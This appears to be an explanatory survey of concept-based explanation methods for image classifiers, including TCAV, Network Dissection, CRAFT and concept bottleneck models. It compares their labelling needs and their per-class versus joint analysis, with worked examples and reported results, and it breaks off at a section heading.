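# Concept-based explanations of neural network classifiers: what annotation they need, and whether they analyse classes separately or together

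## What a concept-based explanation is and what it needs

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of features that people have words for, such as stripes, wheels or yellow paint. These classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned in training rather than from rules written by a programmer. When a network classifies a photograph as "zebra", a user can't see from the output whether it relied on the stripes, the mane or the dry grass in the background. Researchers have worked on concept-based methods for finding this out since about 2017, and Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tabulate about forty of them from up to mid-2023.

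Some concept-based methods need people to outline concepts, such as stripes, in thousands of photographs, while others need no labels. Some look for concepts in the photographs of one class at a time, while others search all classes together. Both choices affect how much work a method takes, whether it is practical for a classifier with a thousand classes, and whether its results can be used to compare classes such as zebra and tiger.

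### From image to embedding to logits

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) writes a classifier as two steps, f(g(x)). The first step, g, turns an image x into an embedding h = g(x), the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes. The second step, f, turns the embedding into logits, one score for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, and a fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. Whoever explains the network chooses the layer at which to split it. A common choice is just before the last layer, because f is then linear, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. g can also take a patch of an image, so that a wheel or a hoof gets its own embedding.

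A heatmap, an older and still popular kind of explanation, colours each pixel by its effect on a class's logit. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this does not explain enough. A ResNet-50, a widely used network, had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The heatmap showed which pixels mattered, but not what about them suggested a shovel. The concept-based explanation attached two concepts to the picture, "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in ImageNet's shovel photographs, and people wear ski pants to clear snow from driveways.

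A heatmap also explains only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) imagine two photographs of cats whose ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. To learn how much ears matter to the class "cat", someone would have to look through the heatmaps of many pictures and form an impression.

### Concept vectors, dictionaries and importance

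Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Inside the network, most methods represent a concept by a concept vector, a direction in the space of embeddings. The further an embedding reaches in the direction for "striped", the more of that concept the image contains. A set of concept vectors v₁, …, vₖ forms a dictionary if weighted sums of them come close to the embeddings:

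h ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The coefficients u₁, …, uₖ give the amount of each concept in the image. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for discovering concepts all solve this approximation problem, under different constraints on the vectors and coefficients. After building the dictionary, the method computes concept importance, a number that measures how much a concept matters to the logit of a class.

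Take a classifier with four classes, zebra, tiger, school bus and taxi, and a dictionary of four concepts. The importances here are invented.

| Concept | Zebra | Tiger | School bus | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| four legs | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| wheels | −2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| yellow or orange | −2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a photograph of a tiger has the coefficients 2 for striped, 1 for four legs, 0 for wheels and 1 for yellow or orange. Its tiger logit is 2×2 + 1×2 + 1×2 = 8 and its zebra logit is 2×3 + 1×2 − 1×2 = 6, while the school bus logit is 3 and the taxi logit is 0. Setting the colour coefficient to zero raises the zebra logit to 8 and lowers the tiger logit to 6. Stripes raise both logits, but they raise the zebra logit more, so tiger ranks above zebra only because of the colour.

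When f is linear, these importances follow from the network's own weights. If w is the list of weights for the class zebra, the zebra logit is w·h plus a constant. Replacing h with the weighted sum turns w·h into u₁(w·v₁) + … + uₖ(w·vₖ), so the importance of concept j to zebras is w·vⱼ, and its contribution in a given photograph is that number times uⱼ. If the network is cut at an earlier layer, f is no longer linear and the importance depends on how it is measured. One can set a coefficient to zero and record the drop in the logit, start with no concepts and add a single one, or multiply each coefficient by the rate at which the logit changes with it. Kůr and colleagues prove that all of these methods agree when f is linear, though they can differ otherwise.

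The dictionary only approximates the embedding, and the part it leaves out may also affect the logits. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the classifier computes. Kumar and Ahuja measure it as the gap between the real logits and those calculated from the explanation by a rule called a surrogate. In the example, the surrogate is the multiplying and adding described in the last paragraphs. Kůr and colleagues bound the error in the logits that f produces from the rebuilt embedding. If f never magnifies a change in the embedding by more than a factor L, this error is at most L times the error in the embedding, with both errors measured as root mean squares. But a reader of the explanation can't calculate f, so Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate simple enough to stand for the reader's own reasoning. They also count errors on every class, not just the predicted one. This matters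 for comparing classes, since an explanation that got the tiger logit exactly right but the zebra logit badly wrong would not help a reader work out why the picture is not a zebra.

### Explaining a trained network, or building one that uses concepts

The explanations described so far are what the surveys call post-hoc, meaning that they explain an existing network without changing it. The alternative is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts from the image (striped 0.9, wheels 0.0) and then predicts the class from those numbers. Kumar and Ahuja warn against confusing concept bottleneck models with post-hoc explanations, since a concept bottleneck model is meant to replace the original classifier.

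Poeta and colleagues base the choice of method on whether the user can modify the model. A hospital that cannot retrain its classifier, for example, can use only post-hoc methods. These methods leave the network's accuracy unchanged, but they cannot guarantee that the network uses the concepts in the explanation. Someone who builds a model from scratch can force its predictions to pass through concepts, though in the simpler designs this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

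### What people have to label

Suppose the four-class example has 1,000 photographs of each class. A method may then require roughly the following work from people.

| Annotation | What a person supplies | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept masks | the pixels that show each concept | up to 16,000 outlines |
| Image-level concept labels | yes or no for each concept in each photograph | 16,000 answers |
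| Class-level concept labels | yes or no for each concept in each class | 16 answers |
| Example images of a concept | a few dozen pictures that show it | 120 pictures, at 30 per concept |
| Class labels only | the class of each photograph | 4,000 labels, which often exist already |
| None | nothing | 0 |

Concept masks carry the most information because they show where a concept is as well as whether it is present. Broden, the dataset that accompanies *Network Dissection* (2017), gets its masks by merging several existing collections. Most of its examples have pixel-level masks, but textures and scenes have labels only for the whole image. Masks can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, also lists rarer forms of concept label, such as a mark at the centre of the concept or a value on a continuous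 scale.

Image-level concept labels are quicker to give, but someone, who may have to be an expert, must label every photograph from which the method learns. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, use the example of grading knee X-rays, where the concepts are things that doctors look for, such as the joint space and bony outgrowths on the femur. They write that concept labels give people control over what the model learns, and so a reason to trust it, but that the human effort required limits how far the approach can scale.

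Class-level concept labels reduce annotation work because a person labels each class once instead of labelling every image. If zebras are labelled as striped, every zebra photograph gets that label, even one that shows only a muzzle. This causes more errors when members of a class differ, as with taxis, which are yellow in New York and mostly black in London. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability P(c | y) that concept c appears in an image of class y, so "yellow" might get 0.6 for taxis.

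When example images are used to define a concept, the classifier's training images need no concept labels. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), uses images that show the concept and random images for contrast. In some of their experiments, the concept set was 30 images from a search engine. This still requires image-level concept labels, but only for a small set separate from the training data. These images are part of the probe dataset, which is all the images, labelled or not, that someone runs through a trained classifier to explain it.

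Methods that use no concept labels still need people, although surveys call them "unsupervised". Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that these methods return clusters or directions without names, so a person has to look at the pictures that belong to each and decide that it means, for example, "striped". Many of the methods also depend on class labels.

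### Where class labels come in, and how predictions can replace them

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *S²COPE* that several concept bottleneck models that take their concepts from a language model need no concept labels but start from a list of class names. Users therefore have to decide what the classes are before they can apply these models to a collection of images.

The classes of a trained classifier are known, and class labels serve mostly to sort the probe dataset, so that a method can search zebra photographs for zebra concepts. Labels can also be used in the calculation itself. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConceptSHAP, which uses them to favour concept vectors from which the classifier can still recover the correct class. Other methods use labels only at the end. *ConceptScope* (Choi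 and Lim, 2025) learns a dictionary of concepts from ImageNet images with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that needs no labels, and then averages the strength of each concept over the images of each class. It studies the dataset more than any classifier, and reports that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on a beach.

Images can be sorted into classes without human labels by running every image in the probe dataset through f(g(x)) and assigning it to the class with the highest logit. Fel, Picard and colleagues do this in CRAFT, mainly because they want to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data, and a set of correctly classified images would leave out biases and failures. For example, the network classifies their astronaut picture as "shovel", which a person would never do. Sorting by prediction groups the picture with the shovel images, so whatever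 raised its shovel logit can appear among the shovel concepts. A method that analyses one class at a time then needs only the network and unlabelled images, although it will have no images to analyse for a class that the network never predicts.

### One class at a time, or all classes together

Per-class analysis finds a separate set of concepts for each class, using only images of that class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe collecting the embeddings of one class, extracting concept vectors from them, scoring each vector's importance to that class, and repeating the process for every other class. Joint analysis finds one set of concepts from images of all classes and relates every class to it. A joint analysis gives results like the table of importances for the four classes, which has a row for each concept and a column for each class.

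A per-class analysis of the same classifier would give four lists instead. Wheels might appear on both the school bus list and the taxi list, but as two different vectors from different photographs. The procedure doesn't establish that these vectors represent the same concept, so somebody has to match them. Ten concepts for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes would also add up to 10,000 vectors. However, a per-class dictionary can use all its vectors for the details of zebras, and a user who only has a question about zebras need not process any other class.

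Whether classes are analysed separately or together can change which concepts a method can find. Principal component analysis, a standard way of building a dictionary, finds the directions in which embeddings vary most. Fel, Boutin and colleagues observe that it may miss the head of a dog if every image shows a dog, because a feature that is always present does not vary. The same feature does vary across images of all four-legged and wheeled classes together, since most of those images show no dog.

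Neither kind of analysis is tied to a kind of label, and each combination has at least one method in it.

| | Per-class analysis | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| With concept labels | TCAV | *Network Dissection* |
| Without concept labels | CRAFT | ConceptSHAP |

The methods with concept labels fit this grid less neatly than the others. TCAV counts as per-class because it measures a concept's importance on the images of one class. However, its vector for "striped" comes from the example pictures and does not depend on the zebra class, so a user can test the same vector on tigers. *Network Dissection* matches one set of labelled concepts with the units inside a network, using images of all kinds, but does not measure the concepts' importance for each class. A concept bottleneck model is a clearer case of labelled concepts that all classes share, but it is a new classifier and does not explain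 an existing one.

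## Labelled concepts used to examine a trained network, 2017 to 2018

Network Dissection and TCAV, both from 2017, use labelled concepts to examine a trained network. Network Dissection finds which of more than a thousand concepts best matches each unit of the network. With TCAV, the user picks a concept and measures whether it makes the network more likely to predict a given class.

### Network Dissection: a concept for each unit

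A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier in 2017, slides many small filters over the image. Each filter, called a unit, outputs an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers had already noticed by eye that some units respond to things people have names for. One unit in a network for recognising places responded to table lamps. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT developed *Network Dissection* to check for such responses automatically in every unit of a layer.

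The labels come from Broden, which has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. It includes only concepts with at least ten images, and the number of images varies greatly between categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. People supplied most of the labels, but a program assigned the colours, which explains why so many images have colour labels.

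To compare one unit with one concept, such as "car", the method takes four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks and mark the pixels above the threshold. This gives the unit a mask of its own.
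4. Over all images with labels of the relevant category, count the pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the car mask, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in either mask)

Suppose the unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the car masks cover 20,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The union is 26,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.15. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU. The MIT group dissected the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, after training it on photographs of places. Of the layer's 256 units, 81 detected objects, among them cars (IoU 0.13) and roads (0.15). Some objects, such as mountains, had more than one detector, so the 81 detectors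 covered only 40 objects.

Two equally large masks reach the IoU threshold of 0.04 if they share only about 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it even in ResNet, the network with the best results. The method limits the scores for large concepts, since a mask that covers 0.5% of positions can't fill something as large as a sky. The MIT group reports that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit really detects cars.

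To test Network Dissection's labels, human raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions. Units in early layers respond mostly to colours and simple textures, for which Broden often has no suitable word.

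To test whether single units match human concepts better than mixtures of units do, the group applied a random rotation to the 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, so the network could classify just as well from the mixtures, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The original units therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do. However, Network Dissection compares concepts with one unit at a time, so it may miss a concept that the network spreads over several units.

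None of the four steps involves a class. A single dissection of a layer gives labels that apply equally to every class, so the work doesn't grow with the number of classes. It also requires no training, only running the images through the network. The labels don't link units to classes, though. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used the labelled units to explain individual predictions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that a match with a mask doesn't show what a unit does, because removing the "car" unit might not affect how the network treats cars. The MIT group examined the causal role of units in a 2020 update of Network Dissection.

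### TCAV: a concept chosen by the user

TCAV tests whether a concept matters to a class, for example whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and computes their embeddings at some layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets, with the striped pictures mostly on one side. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

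The next step is to see how the zebra logit responds to this direction. For a zebra photograph x with the embedding h, Kim and colleagues calculate how fast the logit rises if h moves a tiny distance along v:

S(x) = ∇f_zebra(h) · v

The gradient ∇f_zebra(h) lists the rate at which the zebra logit changes with each number in the embedding. The directional derivative S(x) is positive if moving the embedding slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit of this photograph. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

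As an example with invented numbers, take an embedding of only two numbers, the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6×1 + 0.8×0.5 = 1.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.6×0.5 − 0.8×1 = −0.5 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 0.6×3 − 0.8×2 = 0.2 |

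Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score of "striped" for zebras is 4/5 = 0.8. To get the score for tigers, the user keeps v but uses tiger photographs and the gradient of the tiger logit. If the values are 0.6, −0.4, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.4, the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

Because v stays the same for every class, one collection of striped pictures is enough to compute a score for each of a thousand classes. In the example, stripes raise the class's logit in a larger share of zebra photographs than of tiger photographs. This doesn't mean that stripes add more to the zebra logit than to the tiger logit, because the score uses only the signs of the derivatives. Photograph 5 counts as much as photograph 1, although its derivative is a tenth as large. Kim and colleagues mention that a score could also use the sizes. To find out why the network called one picture a tiger and not a zebra, a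 user would have to compute the derivatives of both logits for that picture.

Just before the last layer, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, because it uses only the sign of S(x). Since f is linear there, its gradient is the same list of weights w for every image, and S(x) is always w·v, the concept importance from the linear case. Scores between 0 and 1 come from earlier layers.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives a concept vector, and that vector may happen to point in a direction that affects the zebra logit. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of the GoogLeNet network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. For concepts that resemble each other, the user can also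 replace the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives. If striped pictures are compared with dotted and meshed ones, the vector represents what makes something striped rather than dotted or meshed.

### What TCAV found, and how far its scores hold still

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on each concept they could check independently. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, so accuracy showed how much each network had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores for the two concepts closely followed these results. Heatmaps of the same networks were much less useful to people. Fifty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used them to identify the more important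 concept and were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

On standard networks, TCAV confirmed that the concept "red" matters to the class "fire engine" and "arms" to "dumbbell". It also found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". TCAV scores for one concept can also be compared across classes, as was done for a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms, which point to a more severe grade, also had a fairly high score for grade 1, which the network often mistook for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would want the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

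Later work has found that the scores can be unstable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) study the effect of the random pictures. A user who draws a new set for each run could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirm this on images, text and tables. But the variance of the score need not fall with it. Suppose a new draw of random pictures tilts v in the zebra example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.87). S(x) for photograph 5 changes from 0.2 to about −0.24, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. When S(x) is near zero, its sign can change like this however many random pictures there are. *α-TCAV* (2026) also traces the problem to the all-or-nothing count. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging over several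 runs helps, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Some problems remain even with more runs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for the same concept can lead to conflicting conclusions at different layers, mix related concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) object to the method's assumptions, because a flat boundary may not separate the concept from everything else and a derivative describes only a tiny step. They also point out that a user can't tell from a high score for "lab coat" whether the network calls everybody in a lab coat a doctor or calls only people in lab coats doctors.

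### The same network explained with two probe datasets

Both methods need a probe dataset with concept labels, and since few exist, researchers tend to use what is available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both part of Broden.

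Network Dissection gave about half of the units very different labels depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* counts 60 such units out of 123, but its supplement lists 69. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Few of these units appear to detect both concepts, since only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both. This check is weak for concepts that are rare in one of the datasets, because there are few examples for a unit's activations to overlap with.

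For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts from ADE20k and again from Pascal, then measured the cosine between the two versions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. It averaged 0.087. The network's embeddings have 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for a concept were barely more alike than chance. Yet each set worked well on its own collection. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the ADE20k vectors ranked them correctly 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal vectors 88%. The two vectors for "sofa" scored 96% and 91%, although their cosine was slightly negative. Presumably many directions can separate sofas from other things, and the classifier uses whatever tends to appear with sofas in its training pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues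 compared only the vectors, so it isn't clear how often the TCAV scores would have differed.

Their third method was a simple baseline that predicts the network's output from an image's concept labels. It explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. The Pascal explanation for "corn field" included dogs, which appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. The collections also differ in other ways. For example, Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, and little of the room.

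In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimate how much of the network each collection could explain at best. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original ones on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. A layer limited to labelled concepts would be expected to do worse, because this one could use the whole embedding. The choice of probe images therefore limits faithfulness regardless of which concepts are labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the training data, but acknowledge that this is difficult because there are few labelled collections.

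### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises toilets and uses them to identify bathrooms. That would be strange if it were worse at recognising toilets than bathrooms. To compare the two, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the embeddings of a ResNet18. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, which is high if the pictures that show the concept or class are ranked near the top, and corrected the score for how common each one is.

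The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was larger on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for features of the birds, where the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. They also used Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that breaks a prediction down into labelled concepts, to explain ten scene classes, and looked at the five most important concepts in each explanation. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. The bathroom class scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%).

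The comparison favours the classes. The network had learned its scenes from well over a million photographs, whereas the researchers trained the concept classifiers on fixed embeddings, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. A concept may therefore score low because it is rare or small in the picture, rather than because the network ignores it. Even so, a low score means that the explanation offers little evidence that the network uses the concept. A screen door, for example, could appear in the explanation simply because it often occurs in the same pictures as a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

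### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection uses all of Broden's 1,197 concepts, and the first concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk to work with shorter lists. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group, and ticked the concepts that were present. The ticks gave a score for each of four classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of a list of concepts.

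| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Network's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The percentage of concepts recognised counts only those that were in the picture. With 32 concepts, people missed more than two in five of these. The accuracy of their guesses hardly changed with the length of the list, and it was only a few points higher than that of the group with example images, who needed less time. Individual results had standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

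The researchers conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' preferences. They showed participants how many predictions explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts accounted for, and asked which they would choose. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study doesn't show a point at which performance drops sharply. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list in exchange for accuracy.

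### What a fixed vocabulary misses, and what it is good for

Network Dissection acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it responds to something people would recognise but Broden has no label for. Such a unit may also get the wrong name. Raters thought one AlexNet unit detected windows, while Network Dissection matched it to the texture "chequered". The procedure always picks the best of the available labels, and with a threshold of 0.04 a poor match can pass. The make-up of the vocabulary probably also affects the totals, since 584 words for objects and 32 for materials give a network many more chances to show an object detector than a material detector. CLIP-Dissect, a later method, makes adding words much easier, though the user still supplies the list.

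TCAV users can add any concept for which they can find pictures, but they have to think of it first. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when they don't. They trained networks to rely on a false clue, for example by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of one age group. To confirm that a network used the clue, they added it to images of other classes and required the network to reassign more than 85% of them to the clue's class. TCAV detected the tag and a striped pattern when the researchers tested for those specific concepts. It was less effective at detecting a blurred background, which is harder to see.

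They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible false clues, and showed each participant either TCAV results, a heatmap, similar training images or no explanation. TCAV was the only explanation that helped people notice the problem, and it did so only when they had been warned and the clue was visible.

People often want to confirm or reject a suspicion about a network. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili note that experts in many fields already know which concepts ought to matter. A doctor who checks a flu classifier wants to know how it treats fever, and may have no interest in other concepts that a program finds. A method that discovers concepts might never produce one for fever, and its absence wouldn't show that the network ignores fever. With TCAV, the doctor can test for fever directly and get a score, although a score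 near 0.5 may also come from a badly learned vector.

Choosing the concepts beforehand also makes the statistics simpler. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls* (2026) applies TCAV to seven preset concepts, using images of 166 melanomas and 166 harmless skin lesions. It runs TCAV 20 times for each concept and compares the scores with those of vectors learned from random images alone, instead of assuming that chance gives 0.5. Because the number of concepts is fixed, the audit can correct for the risk that one of the seven tests succeeds by luck. If a researcher searches many possible concepts and reports the most striking ones, it is much harder to say how many tests the correction should allow for.

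## Labelled concepts built into the classifier, from 2020

Network Dissection and TCAV can find a concept only if the network has learned it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks to predict a list of named concepts and to classify each image from those predictions alone.

### A concept predictor and a label predictor

A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), like the classifiers in the earlier sections, but g, the concept predictor, outputs one score per named concept instead of an embedding with unnamed dimensions. The label predictor, f, then predicts the class from these scores. Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and penalise errors on the concepts during training. The training images need concept labels as well as class labels, but new images need neither.

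They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** the concept predictor learns from images and concept labels, while the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- **Sequential:** the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising the error on classes plus λ times the error on concepts. If λ is small, the scores may drift away from the concepts whose names they carry.

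A user who notices a wrong concept score can correct it, and the label predictor then recalculates the class. Suppose the importances in the four-class example are the weights of a linear label predictor, and the image is a tiger in poor light. The concept predictor gives 1 for "striped" and "four legs", and 0 for "wheels" and "yellow or orange". The user corrects the colour score to 1.

| | Zebra | Tiger | School bus | Taxi |
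|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| After the correction | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 |

The prediction changes from zebra to tiger. The analysis covers all classes together because they share one list of concepts. The colour score means the same thing for tigers and taxis, so a user can compare two classes by comparing their weights.

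### What the first bottleneck models achieved

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 concepts for it, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | X-ray error (root mean square, in grades) | Birds given the wrong species |
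|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. Concept labels can therefore make up for a shortage of images, and adding them may be worth the effort in medicine if a doctor has to look at each image anyway.

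The bottleneck models got 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's embeddings, which is how TCAV finds concepts. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so low error rates are easy to achieve. The F1 score is more informative because it accounts for both missed concepts and false alarms. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the linear classifiers.

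To simulate corrections by an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true labels. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, since its label predictor had been trained on true concept labels. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, corrections slightly increased the error, because the label predictor had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts.

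Sharing concepts between classes also helped when backgrounds changed. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species have black wings, so the concept predictor was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any one of them.

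### Two sets of labels for the same birds

In the original CUB dataset, only one crowd worker labelled each photograph, marking 312 attributes and how certain they were of each. This produced about 3.7 million judgments. The workers were not bird experts, and some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues turned the image-level labels into class-level labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They acknowledge that this makes some labels wrong, for instance where males, females and young birds of a species look different. They then dropped concepts found in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Later studies of concept bottleneck models mostly use this version of the labels.

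Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels, which agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the judgments the workers were most certain of removes nearly half of the pairs but raises agreement only to 84%. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw the concept but the class-level label is "absent". In the rest, the class-level label is "present" but the worker did not mark the concept, often because the part was out of sight.

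A model that reproduced the workers' marks perfectly would therefore score 82% against the class-level labels, while the bottleneck models in the audit score about 95%. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since a majority vote cancels some workers' mistakes and a good model could be more accurate than one worker. But when a leg is outside the picture, a model has to use other information to get its label right.

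### Why a class-level label teaches the species

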